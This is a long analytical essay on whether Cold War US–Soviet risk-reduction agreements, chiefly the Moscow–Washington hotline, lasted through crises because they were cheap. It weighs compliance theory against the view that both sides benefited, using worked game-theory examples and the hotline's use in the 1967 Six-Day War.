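# Did Cold War risk-reduction measures survive crises because they were cheap and marginal?

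## The measures, the crises they outlasted and the dispute over why

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of modest agreements meant to prevent an unintended war. The best known set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Another laid down rules for warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas. Neither agreement took any missiles or ships out of service. The two agreements stayed in force while the United States cut off grain sales, shelved an arms treaty and let scientific exchanges lapse. Advocates of US–China cooperation on artificial intelligence now cite them as precedents, but skeptics answer that they lasted because they required almost nothing of either country.

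### What a risk-reduction measure is

A risk-reduction measure is an arrangement between rivals meant to prevent accidental or unwanted war without limiting their weapons. Many writers place such arrangements in the broader category of "confidence-building measures". *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, a report for the Carter Center by Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024), uses the analyst Alan Vick's definition, which covers any step, by one side or both, that might inhibit unintended escalation or help the two sides control it once it has begun.

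The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the idea urgent. As Steven Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, some messages took many hours to arrive, and at one point the White House tried to guess Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters. Policymakers concluded that neither side was likely to choose nuclear war, and that if one started, the cause would probably be an accident, a misreading or a message that arrived too late. Faster communication might reduce that danger more than a ceiling on missile numbers, which does little about it.

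Arms limits restrict the weapons themselves. The interim agreement that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, and later treaties required missiles to be destroyed. A government that signs such a treaty gives up something its armed forces might want and has to worry about whether the other side is cheating. The naval rules of 1972 do not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either navy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But Miller, like many others, counts the hotline as the first US–Soviet arms control agreement, so a general attack on "arms control" can include measures that don't limit weapons.

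Trade and scientific exchange also deliver things that each side wants for their own sake, such as grain, machinery or research, and a government can withhold them to punish the other. Punishing a rival by cutting the hotline is much harder, because the government that cuts it also loses the ability to get a message through.

### The measures

Five agreements make up the usual list.

- **June 20, 1963: the hotline.** Each government keeps its end of the link working continuously and delivers incoming messages promptly to its head of government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. The link began as a teletype and not a telephone.
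- **September 30, 1971: the Accidents Agreement.** Each side must notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Under the text in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each must also announce in advance any missile launch that will pass beyond its own territory toward the other.
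- **May 25, 1972: the Incidents at Sea Agreement.** Ships and aircraft must avoid collisions, keep from interfering with the other side's formations and refrain from simulated attacks; the two sides meet every year to review how the rules are working.
- **September 15, 1987: the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.** Each side staffs a center in its capital and uses a dedicated link to send the notices that other agreements require, as the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* sets out.
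- **May 31, 1988: launch notices.** Each side gives at least 24 hours' warning of the date, launch area and impact area of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*.

### The crises

Six episodes come up most often as tests of these agreements.

- **June 1967, the Six-Day War.** Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria while Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. The two governments feared that their clients would drag them into a direct clash.
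- **October 1973, the Yom Kippur War.** Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Late in the war Moscow threatened to send troops on its own, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world.
- **December 1979, Afghanistan.** Soviet forces invaded. President Carter embargoed grain, led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics and asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, a second treaty limiting strategic weapons, which the United States never ratified.
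- **December 1981, Poland.** The Polish government imposed martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union. President Reagan blamed Moscow, suspended flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot and declined to renew exchange agreements on energy, science and technology.
- **September 1983, the Korean airliner.** A Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan refused to renew an agreement on cooperation in transport.
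- **March 1985, Major Nicholson.** A Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer serving in a military liaison mission that the Soviets had themselves accredited.

The claim that Cold War measures survived these six crises applies to only three agreements. Only the hotline was in place for all six. The Accidents Agreement and the naval rules came after the first and survived the other five. The risk reduction centers and the launch notices came after the last, when relations were improving fast, so whatever they have outlasted since, they are not evidence of endurance in these crises.

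The crises were also of two kinds. In 1967 and 1973 there was a real chance that American and Soviet forces would clash, the situation the hotline was built for. Afghanistan, Poland, the airliner and Nicholson were ruptures in political relations, in which Washington looked for ways to show its anger. An agreement's survival through a rupture shows that neither government chose it as a target for retaliation, but does not show that it would work in a military confrontation.

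Still, the two governments added to these measures during the ruptures. Talks on adding facsimile machines to the hotline opened in Moscow in August 1983, a few weeks before the airliner went down. That winter the Soviet Union broke off the main negotiations on nuclear missiles, but the hotline talks continued, with rounds in January, April and July 1984, and the two governments signed an agreement on July 17. The following June, less than three months after Nicholson's death, they signed a new understanding on the Accidents Agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. The June understanding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same session also produced one on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, so at least one arms limit was getting routine attention too.

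### Two explanations

The skeptical explanation is that the measures survived because they demanded little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that governments keep most of their treaties because most treaties call for only "modest departures" from what they would have done anyway. If an agreement changes little, governments gain little by cheating on it, and nobody has to enforce it. On this reading, the hotline survived the crisis over Afghanistan because keeping it required little of either side. A government angry enough to give up grain sales still had no reason to shut down a teletype link, so the link's survival doesn't show whether rivals will keep an agreement that requires real sacrifice.

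Opponents of arms control in general often make a blunter claim, which Brad Roberts, a scholar of nuclear strategy, reports as the view that arms control is possible only when it is not necessary. Dodge (2025), in *Proceedings*, a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, writes that arms control has played an important role in American security "for worse rather than better". Downs and colleagues are more careful. They allow that an undemanding agreement might have fairly large benefits, and object only to using its good record to predict how demanding agreements will perform. Their argument does not show that the hotline was useless.

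Defenders of the measures argue that they survived because both sides benefited. Before the hotline existed, Kennedy said that the two powers shared a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war and that a direct link could spare both of them dangerous delays and misreadings. If that is right, a crisis gives each side more reason to keep the link. An Air University review of the historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* interprets the naval record this way, arguing that navies coordinated their behavior because of political tension as well as in spite of it. Witherspoon and colleagues, drawing on the analyst Richard Darilek, add that confidence-building measures stayed relatively reliable through good and bad periods in US–Soviet relations. That last point describes the measures' survival without explaining it, so a skeptic can accept it too.

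Much of the evidence can support either side of the dispute. When Washington proposed a separate agreement on launch notices in 1988, it and Moscow already had very similar language in a draft of a larger arms treaty, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). A skeptic will say the two governments were writing down what both were ready to do, while a defender will say they had both recognized a shared danger. Both descriptions are accurate, and they conflict only if one assumes that an agreement that is easy to reach must be worth little.

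### Cheap, marginal, surviving

The dispute runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

One question is whether a measure was cheap, meaning that a government gave up little money, military freedom or secrecy to keep it. Treaty texts and budgets largely answer this, and a measure could be cheap in one of these respects but not another. The hotline needed some equipment and a few trained operators. The naval rules cost almost nothing but barred maneuvers that captains had been using to harass one another. Launch notices reveal information, but the 1988 agreement limited how much. For a missile fired from a submarine, a government need only name the body of water or the quarter of the ocean from which the launch will come.

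It is much harder to tell whether a measure was marginal, in the sense that it made little difference to safety. That requires some idea of what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe how October 1973 would have gone without the hotline. A low cost does not show that a measure was marginal. In the conclusion to his study of hotlines, Miller quotes the strategist Desmond Ball, who wrote that an improved hotline's costs were "virtually insignificant" and its utility in a nuclear exchange "incalculable". Ball wanted this improved line built and thought the existing one would not hold up through such an exchange. His remark therefore shows how a measure can be cheap without being marginal, but leaves open whether the actual hotline was such a measure. A measure can also reduce safety. A hotline can carry threats as easily as reassurance, and Miller finds that at one moment in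 1967 it made the crisis worse.

The third question, whether a measure survived, is mostly a matter of record, but answering it does not settle the other two. An agreement that costs nothing may last for decades out of inertia, whether it is valuable or worthless. Other cases are a better test of the two explanations than the survivors are. If cheapness were enough to carry an agreement through a crisis, cheap agreements should seldom fail. If governments keep only what costs them little, costly agreements between enemies should seldom last.

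"Survived" also needs care, since an agreement can remain in force without anybody using it. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the hotline as in force in January 2020. *Beyond the Hotline*, a press article preserved in CIA files, describes how operators in Washington and Moscow kept the line in working order by exchanging test messages every hour, the American ones usually light poetry or prose. Yet Miller notes that the line went unused in a crisis, during the weeks of rising tension before the 1967 war, and carried twenty messages once the fighting had started. The parties can also violate an agreement that is in force and working. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the naval rules six times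 in eight days in April 1980, and after two further incidents the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review meeting.

What counts as use varies by measure. Navies follow or break the rules at sea whenever their ships meet, and every missile test requires a launch notice. The duty to report a nuclear accident under the 1971 agreement applies only if there is an accident, so years without a report might mean that the duty was ignored or that no accident happened. The risk reduction centers were never meant to manage crises. According to the State Department, they handle daily notifications, while diplomats and the hotline handle crises.

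## The argument that easy agreements prove little

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had found that governments kept most of their treaties, even though almost nobody punished violations. The scholars inferred that international cooperation depends heavily on patient handling of problems and little on threats. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the inference, for a reason that applies to any agreement admired for lasting.

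### Why a good record can mislead

Their illustration is a school orchestra. A music teacher complains that budget cuts are ruining school music. A school board member who pushed for the cuts goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that cut nothing, and counts the mistakes. The orchestras in both districts make few, although hers rehearse 75 percent less, so she decides that rehearsals were a waste of money. But an orchestra short of rehearsals will probably choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't tell from her count what the cuts did.

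Governments choose the terms that they will later have to keep, and they rarely spend years negotiating a text that they expect everyone to violate. A high rate of compliance therefore cannot show whether governments would honor almost any agreement, however demanding, or sign only undemanding ones because they know they would break the others.

The board member lacked a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation". Ideally, depth would be the share of the available joint benefits that an agreement captures. But hardly anyone can say what a perfect treaty would achieve, so they use how far the agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which is easier to estimate. For a tariff treaty, a researcher would compare the agreed tariff with the one the country would otherwise have charged, estimated from the tariff on the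 day of signing or the trend in earlier years.

An agreement can be deep by one of these definitions and shallow by the other. Downs and colleagues concede that where a policy area offers little room for cooperation, measuring depth by the change in states' behavior will make an agreement look shallower than it is. An agreement might also secure most of the available benefit while requiring only a small change in behavior. Defenders of the hotline believe something like this about it, and measuring that change cannot show whether they are right.

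### Deeper agreements need larger threats

Selection alone would show only that the record is uninformative. Downs and colleagues add a model to argue that demanding agreements need enforcement. In the model, two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty agree to cut their tariffs by the same amount. Each country gains when both cut, but it gains more if it keeps its own tariff high while the other cuts. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, and the prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example.

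If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for some number of periods, and both go back to high tariffs. The two countries also discount the future. A benefit in the next period counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now, so the discount factor is 0.95. Suppose that a cheating country gains G before the other reacts and then loses L in every period of punishment. Cheating does not pay as long as

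G ≤ L × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ),

where n is the number of periods that the punishment lasts. The sum in the brackets is about 1.85 for two periods, and it approaches 19 if the punishment never ends. So if one round of cheating brings more than 19 times what a period of lost cooperation costs, no length of punishment can hold the agreement together.

As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. In an invented tariff problem that Downs and colleagues compute, a 5 percent cut requires the threat of two periods of punishment. Even if each side threatens to abandon the treaty forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is 37.19 percent. A deeper cut would collapse even if both sides would be better off with it. The 37 percent limit is specific to this example and is not a ceiling on arms treaties, but in other subjects too, the threat needed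 tends to grow with the size of the commitment.

The threat also has to be believable. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" As Roberts recounts, Iklé doubted that restoring the pre-treaty military balance would be enough, because a violator might expect to end up no worse off than before if caught, and better off if not. Iklé wanted the injured side to be visibly ready to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race.

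Some data support the link between depth and enforcement. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a correlation of 0.74 between the two across a set of environmental agreements with many members. He presents this as a first step, and it is only a first step here too, because the agreements covered problems such as pollution, where no party feared attack from another. The correlation could also arise either because enforcement made depth possible or because governments that already wanted a deep agreement were more willing to accept penalties.

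### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes (1993), who are among the scholars under attack, argue in *On Compliance* that treaties do well and that breaches are exceptions, usually with innocent causes. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to carry it out, or economic and social conditions may have changed. They therefore favor better ways of settling disputes, practical help, and enough openness for everyone to see what is going on. If suspicion remains, the other parties ask the government to explain itself and keep asking until they have disposed of every excuse. The government must then either conform or openly break the rule, which Chayes and Chayes call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

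On this view, a treaty can survive a good deal of violation. Washington accused Moscow of egregious breaches of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses and pressed hard for a remedy, but it did not abandon the treaty. The naval rules of the same year support this view even better. At their yearly review meetings, each navy can complain about the other's reckless captains, so neither government has to choose between retaliating and letting the matter go.

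Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers widely ignored it for more than twenty years. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require that new tankers carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water. Compliance was soon nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that an inspector can easily check whether a ship has the tanks, whereas measuring a discharge in mid-ocean is very hard. Downs and colleagues reply that easy inspection would have achieved little if ports had been unable to turn away a ship without the right certificate, or to detain it at a cost to its operator of some $20,000 a day.

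The two accounts are compatible, since inspection allowed the ports to apply the penalty. But nobody could detain a superpower's navy in port. During the Cold War each side could punish the other only by retaliating or by withdrawing from cooperation. The managerial view may explain why the Cold War measures lasted among governments that already wanted them to last, but it explains less where a government could gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the major navies after the First World War. Ambiguous wording can't explain the two American aircraft carriers that exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, or the Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

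### The older charge against arms control

Downs and colleagues think that rivals can comply with demanding agreements if they are willing to enforce them. The strategist Colin Gray, by contrast, thought that arms control had never worked and never could. His *House of Cards* (1992) rests on what he called the arms control paradox, that the more strongly nations want to fight each other, the less interest they take in limiting their weapons. Sibylle Bauer attributes to Gray the claim that Roberts reports, that arms control is possible only when it is not necessary. A 2022 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable quotes a milder line of Gray's, that arms control "works best when least needed", which would still allow it some use.

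Critics in Washington still make this charge. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) calls it "culturally egotistical" to assume that opponents share American goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) compares Dodge's history of arms control with Gray's books and argues that hostile governments arm to pursue their political aims, regardless of the agreements they have signed.

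Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, answer that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Their leading example from bad times, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, is not very good, because relations were already improving when it was signed. Their example of cheating is better. In the early 1980s Moscow was building a radar that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, and many in Washington wanted to resolve the violation before signing anything new. The two governments negotiated the 1987 treaty anyway and dealt with the radar afterwards.

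Gray's paradox is a stronger argument against limits on weapons than against measures such as the hotline. It depends on the assumption that governments fight because they want to. If that is how wars start, a country bent on war will ignore a launch notice as readily as a missile ceiling, and critics can fairly call both useless. But two governments can be bitter enemies and still not want to go to war over a misread radar screen. Miller finds this attitude in October 1962, when Washington and Moscow, during an intense confrontation, "shared the urgent goal of preventing unwanted nuclear escalation" and feared that they would fail. Trachtenberg's warning about shared goals doesn't apply here, because the rivals need to share only the goal of avoiding a war that neither wants.

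Whether risk-reduction measures were marginal therefore depends largely on how likely accidental war was. Someone who thinks the danger was negligible should regard every such measure as marginal, even if both sides kept it faithfully.

### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

The tariff model depends on a temptation to break the rules, and some rules create almost none. Driving on the correct side of the road requires no sacrifice, and hardly any driver is tempted to do otherwise, yet traffic would be lethal without the rule. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each side wants to follow the common rule as long as the other does. The sides may disagree about which rule to adopt, which can make negotiation hard, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by breaking it.

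Downs and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument, which leaves the hotline's value open. They tie the need for enforcement to mixed-motive games, and they write that if such games matter less than theorists assume, "the argument fizzles". They do not try to sort treaties by whether they involve such games, because a government's true preferences are so hard to observe. They also limit their main claim to treaties that make states cut back some behavior that hurts everybody, such as high tariffs or growing arsenals, which the hotline does not do. When they discuss the arms agreements that the United States has signed since 1945, they apply the phrase "however valuable" to a group that includes the hotline. The agreements whose depth they then assess, from SALT onward, are limits on weapons.

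Two years later Downs went further, writing that coordination agreements are stable because both parties expect to do better by following them than by acting alone. His typical examples include rules for handling emergencies at sea and for giving notice of nuclear accidents. He does not name the US–Soviet agreements, and his examples may well refer to other treaties on similar subjects. Still, Downs, whose work best supports the skeptical case, attributes the stability of very similar measures to mutual advantage.

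One reason not to take this as a victory for the defenders is that coordination covers empty agreements as well as useful ones. Downs observes that new regional bodies, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in its early years, often produce little more than statements of principle and forums for talks, and governments have no reason to break those either. So a rule that lasts because nobody gains by breaking it might be useful, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, or it might achieve very little.

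Some measures also fit the model better than others. The hotline is close to a pure case, since neither government could build or use the link without the other. The naval rules fit it only partly. Both navies want to avoid a collision, but a captain might like to crowd the other side's ships while the rules protect his own. Notices of missile launches give away information that a military may prefer to keep secret. Egel and Vaynman stress this last problem, arguing that two states can both want an agreement and still fail to reach one because the openness it requires would expose too much.

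Even a channel for messages is a coordination game only if both sides want to communicate. A government may prefer not to answer if it thinks it can win concessions by looking reckless, or if it needs time to find out what its own forces have done. Miller allows that ambiguity can sometimes help to defuse a crisis, but a government may also want it for worse reasons. Messages sent through a channel that costs almost nothing can then go unanswered just when the other side needs a reply.

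### A small cost against a very large loss

An example with invented numbers shows how a cheap measure with a tiny effect can still be worth having. Suppose that a channel between two rivals costs each of them 1 unit a year and that a dangerous crisis comes about once in ten years. Without the channel, 1 percent of crises end in a war that costs each side 100,000 units. With the channel, 0.9 percent do. In an average year the channel then saves each side

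0.1 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 10 units,

which is ten times what it costs. Once a crisis has begun, its probability is no longer one in ten but certain, and the channel is worth 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units. A government that cut the link at that moment to show its anger would give up ten times as much as it would in an ordinary year.

Now suppose that the same rivals have also agreed to limit the missiles they deploy, which is worth 10 units a year to each, and that each keeps spare missiles in storage. In calm times, a government that secretly deploys its spares gains 20 units before the other side finds out and ends the treaty. It then loses 10 units every year, a loss of 190 units in present value at a discount factor of 0.95, so cheating leaves it worse off. In a crisis, however, the extra missiles might decide a war that could begin within weeks, and they might be worth 300 units, more than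 the government would lose when the treaty ended.

| Invented units | Calm year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of keeping the channel | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of keeping the channel | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from breaking the missile limit | 20 | 300 |
| Later loss from breaking the missile limit | 190 | 190 |

A crisis makes governments more inclined to keep a communication channel, but it also tempts them to break a missile limit. This difference holds only for limits they can break quickly. Nobody builds a new missile force in a two-week crisis, so governments would be tempted to break a production ban mainly in a confrontation that lasted for years.

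With the same numbers, experience is weak evidence about whether a measure was marginal. The chance of avoiding war through six crises is 94.1 percent without the channel and 94.7 percent with it, so a historian looking back on six peaceful outcomes could not tell from them whether the channel had lowered the risk. On average, the channel would have to operate through a thousand crises to prevent one war.

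A skeptic can rightly object that the result depends entirely on the assumed tenth of a percentage point. If the channel carried a threat that made matters worse, or if leaders took risks because they expected to talk their way out, the same arithmetic with the sign reversed would give a loss of 10 units a year on top of the channel's upkeep. Whether the actual hotline helped depends on what the two governments sent over it and what they did afterwards.

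### What the cases should show

If the Cold War measures survived simply because they were cheap, other cheap agreements should seldom have failed, whatever their subject, and costly ones should seldom have lasted unless somebody enforced them. Governments should also have treated the surviving measures with some indifference, letting equipment age and seldom using it when it mattered.

If the measures survived because both sides wanted them, how easy they were to keep should matter less than what each government stood to gain by breaking them during a crisis. Easy measures should then fail wherever one side gains from silence, surprise or the freedom to harass. Some demanding agreements should last, if both sides would be worse off without them. Governments should also use the measures more as danger rises, and repair or extend them after a bad experience.

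Violations provide another test. Downs and colleagues expect a disproportionate share of them to involve rules that governments are tempted to break. If they are right, complaints should be common for the naval rules, which a captain can gain from breaking, and rare for the hotline. If the managerial view is right, the two sides should be able to tolerate frequent complaints as long as they have a regular forum for discussing them, and similar rules without such a forum should do worse.

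The two main explanations could both be partly right. If there are examples of easy measures that failed but none of demanding ones that survived, the most likely conclusion is that a measure lasts only if it is easy and both sides want it.

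## The Moscow–Washington hotline

### An easy idea that waited for a crisis

The hotline was suggested several years before it was built. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, first suggested to US officials in 1958 that they set up a direct link with Moscow. In 1960 Gorkin put the idea to Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both expressed interest. The equipment already existed. But *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990) recounts that State Department officials feared a president would talk to the Soviet leader without their knowledge, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. Moscow would discuss a link only as part of general disarmament. Washington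 formally proposed one in April 1962, and the talks stalled.

The Cuban missile crisis came six months later. Near its end, Khrushchev used Radio Moscow to announce that he was withdrawing his missiles, because a message through diplomatic channels would have taken too long to reach Kennedy. In December the United States repeated its proposal, and Moscow accepted it in April 1963. The negotiators finished the text in nineteen sessions between May 6 and June 20, and the link opened at the end of August.

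The hotline was technically easy and both leaders liked the idea, but it made no progress until they had been badly frightened. This suggests that low demands were not enough to get even this agreement signed. It doesn't refute the skeptics' argument, which is about why agreements survive, not how they begin.

### Equipment, cost and upkeep

The first hotline was a telegraph cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. The messages travelled in code at 66 words a minute. The negotiators rejected the telephone that Gorkin had imagined. A leader on the telephone might lose his temper or phrase something badly, interpreters might make it worse, and nobody can take back a spoken sentence. A written message gives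 the other side time to think and leaves a record.

The cable was easy to break. Thacher collects press reports that a Danish bulldozer driver cut it in 1965, a Finnish farmer plowed through it, a Soviet freighter ran aground on it and a thief stole 20 feet of it.

The hotline was cheap by all three standards: money, military freedom and secrecy. An annex to the agreement allocated the costs, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Thacher, an officer in the US Army's Signal Corps, writes that negotiators made sure the two sides contributed equally, but he gives no sum, so readers have to judge the expense from the equipment. The hotline began with a leased cable, a radio circuit and some teletype machines, and satellite ground stations in both countries were added later. Even with those, it must have cost very little compared with a weapons program. It also left both governments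 free to do what they liked with their forces, and they protected their secrets by not using their latest cipher machines on the line.

The two governments upgraded it three times.

- **1971.** They agreed to add two satellite routes, one Soviet and one commercial. These did not enter service until January 1978, after almost four years of tests, and the cable stayed on as a backup.
- **1984.** They agreed to add facsimile machines, which could send a whole page, a map or a chart at once. The United States supplied the machines, and the Soviet Union moved its satellite route to a newer satellite. The teletypes went silent in 1988.
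- **2007.** They created a dedicated computer network for email, which began operating on January 1, 2008, as Miller reports.

The two governments probably weren't indifferent to the hotline, since they didn't let it decay. They replaced the fragile cable route first, as they would if they expected to need the line. But they moved slowly. The satellite routes took more than six years to enter service, and the 66-word-per-minute teletype remained in use for over two decades, although ordinary diplomatic communications had overtaken it by the late 1960s.

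The 1984 upgrade is the best evidence that both sides valued the link, because they negotiated it during one of the worst periods in their relations. The Reagan administration had also proposed a separate link between the two militaries and faster data lines between each government and its embassy in the other's capital, but the Soviet side did not want to discuss either. Thacher reports a suggestion that Moscow disliked the idea of a military link and did not want to appear to be reducing tensions while the United States was deploying new missiles in Europe. The Soviet government was willing to improve an existing channel but not to open new ones, so a skeptic can fairly say that the proposal that changed least was the one that succeeded.

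DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), an article by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported that the hotline still existed and ran on modern technology eighteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The historian Bernd Greiner told the broadcaster that outsiders could not know whether anyone had used it during the war. The link is presumably still in place in 2026, since it had outlasted every earlier rupture, but the 2023 article cannot confirm that and does not address whether either president would use it.

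### June 1967

Neither side used the hotline during the crisis that led to the Six-Day War. On May 12, 1967, Moscow gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt expelled United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula, sent in its own army and then closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to each other through their embassies during these weeks. Kosygin took five days to answer Johnson's letter of May 22, and in his reply he held the United States responsible for anything Israel might do. In his next letter, Johnson proposed that the two of them act in parallel, but Kosygin never answered.

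Simon and Simon count the silence against Moscow, which they think was not trying very hard to prevent a war. But Johnson didn't use the hotline either, and their 2017 study examines only the Soviet side. The simplest explanation is that neither leader thought the matter urgent enough yet, or that neither thought the hotline would help. These three weeks are strong evidence for the view that the hotline was marginal, since it was available throughout the time when diplomacy might have stopped the war. But Kennedy had wanted it to prevent a war between the superpowers, and the war that began on June 5 was between Israel and its neighbors.

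Kosygin used the hotline that morning. His message reached Washington just before 8 a.m., and the State Department's *Editorial Note* calls it the first substantive message since the line opened. According to the website The Liberty Incident, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the US terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House.

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, reviewed the messages again in 1968 for the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He remembered that the Soviet side asked more than once whether Johnson was at the machine. The American operators asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address the premier, so Johnson's first reply began "Comrade Kosygin", and the Russians wondered whether the President was making fun of them.

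Moscow and Washington had exchanged twenty messages over the hotline by June 10. Nineteen were between the two leaders, and the other was a copy of a telegram from the US secretary of state to the Soviet foreign minister. Messages averaged 99 words from Moscow and 167 from Washington, so even at 66 words a minute, a typical one took less than three minutes to transmit. Most of the delay came from translating, arguing and drafting.

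It is hard to say what Kosygin meant by his first message, and its text fits two readings. He called for an end to the fighting and hinted that Washington should restrain Israel, but proposed nothing specific. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted the message before the war began. It mentioned only Egypt and Israel, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, and it could have arrived later by ordinary means without any harm. They suggest that Moscow may have been playing for time while it still hoped for an Arab victory. Three years later, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) presented the message much more favourably, as the start of a more trusting conversation in which Kosygin dropped the threats of his May letter and spoke of a duty that the great powers shared.

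On June 6 the hotline was faster than the rest of Soviet diplomacy, which caused trouble for Moscow. Kosygin asked for a cease-fire and a withdrawal to the earlier armistice lines, and Johnson answered by supporting a resolution that called for both. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, acting on instructions that had reached him late, accepted a cease-fire with no withdrawal. Thompson recalled that the President's advisers were elated, and that they would probably have accepted the withdrawal clause if Moscow had held out for it. The Soviet Union thus got a worse deal for its allies than the one Johnson had endorsed over the hotline that morning.

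Johnson used the same message to complain about Soviet broadcasts that accused the United States of taking part in the fighting. The Pentagon had already denied this publicly, and American diplomats had done so privately, to little effect. Johnson now told Kosygin to check for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which had seen no American planes in action, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin also told the Egyptian ambassador that he had Johnson's personal word. He didn't tell Johnson any of this, so American officials kept trying to rebut an accusation that Moscow had privately dropped.

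Two days later Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Johnson sent aircraft toward the scene. Moscow might have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention, so he told Kosygin over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had. Thompson thought this "a very successful use of the hot line" and remembered that it made a big impression on the Russians.

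The *Liberty* exchange is the best evidence in the record that the hotline helped, because it dealt with the kind of misunderstanding the designers had in mind. It doesn't prove that the hotline averted anything, because Johnson sent the same explanation through the embassies in both capitals, and Soviet leaders might have waited for it before doing anything rash. But the hotline certainly gave Kosygin the explanation before he had heard about the attack from anyone else.

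### The threat of June 10

By the last day of the Six-Day War, Israel had broken through on the Golan Heights, and Soviet leaders feared for Damascus. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, a list of declassified documents, gives the times when operators sent six hotline messages that morning.

| Sent (Washington time) | From | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | Kosygin | Unless Israel stops within hours, Moscow will act, "including military" steps |
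| 9:39 | Johnson | Washington is pressing Israel, which seems to be complying |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | Israel is still advancing on Damascus |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Asks Kosygin to confirm that he has pressed Syria to stop |
| 11:31 | Kosygin | Moscow has just been in touch with Damascus |
| 11:58 | Johnson | Hopes for joint work toward a lasting peace |

Johnson received the first message at 9:05. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". The advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down, but Johnson chose a calm reply with no threat in it. He conveyed the threat by turning the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force in the Mediterranean, toward the fighting. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, described the decision for the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. McNamara asked about turning the fleet while Johnson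 was briefly out of the room, and Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines shadowing it would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson approved the idea when he came back, and McNamara gave the order by telephone.

Research cited in Simon and Simon's 2020 study concludes that the order to move the fleet went out too late to affect the Soviet position, although McNamara later described the move as a signal of determination. The list of documents is consistent with this research. It places the Joint Chiefs' written order after Johnson's message of 10:58, more than an hour after Kosygin had stopped making threats.

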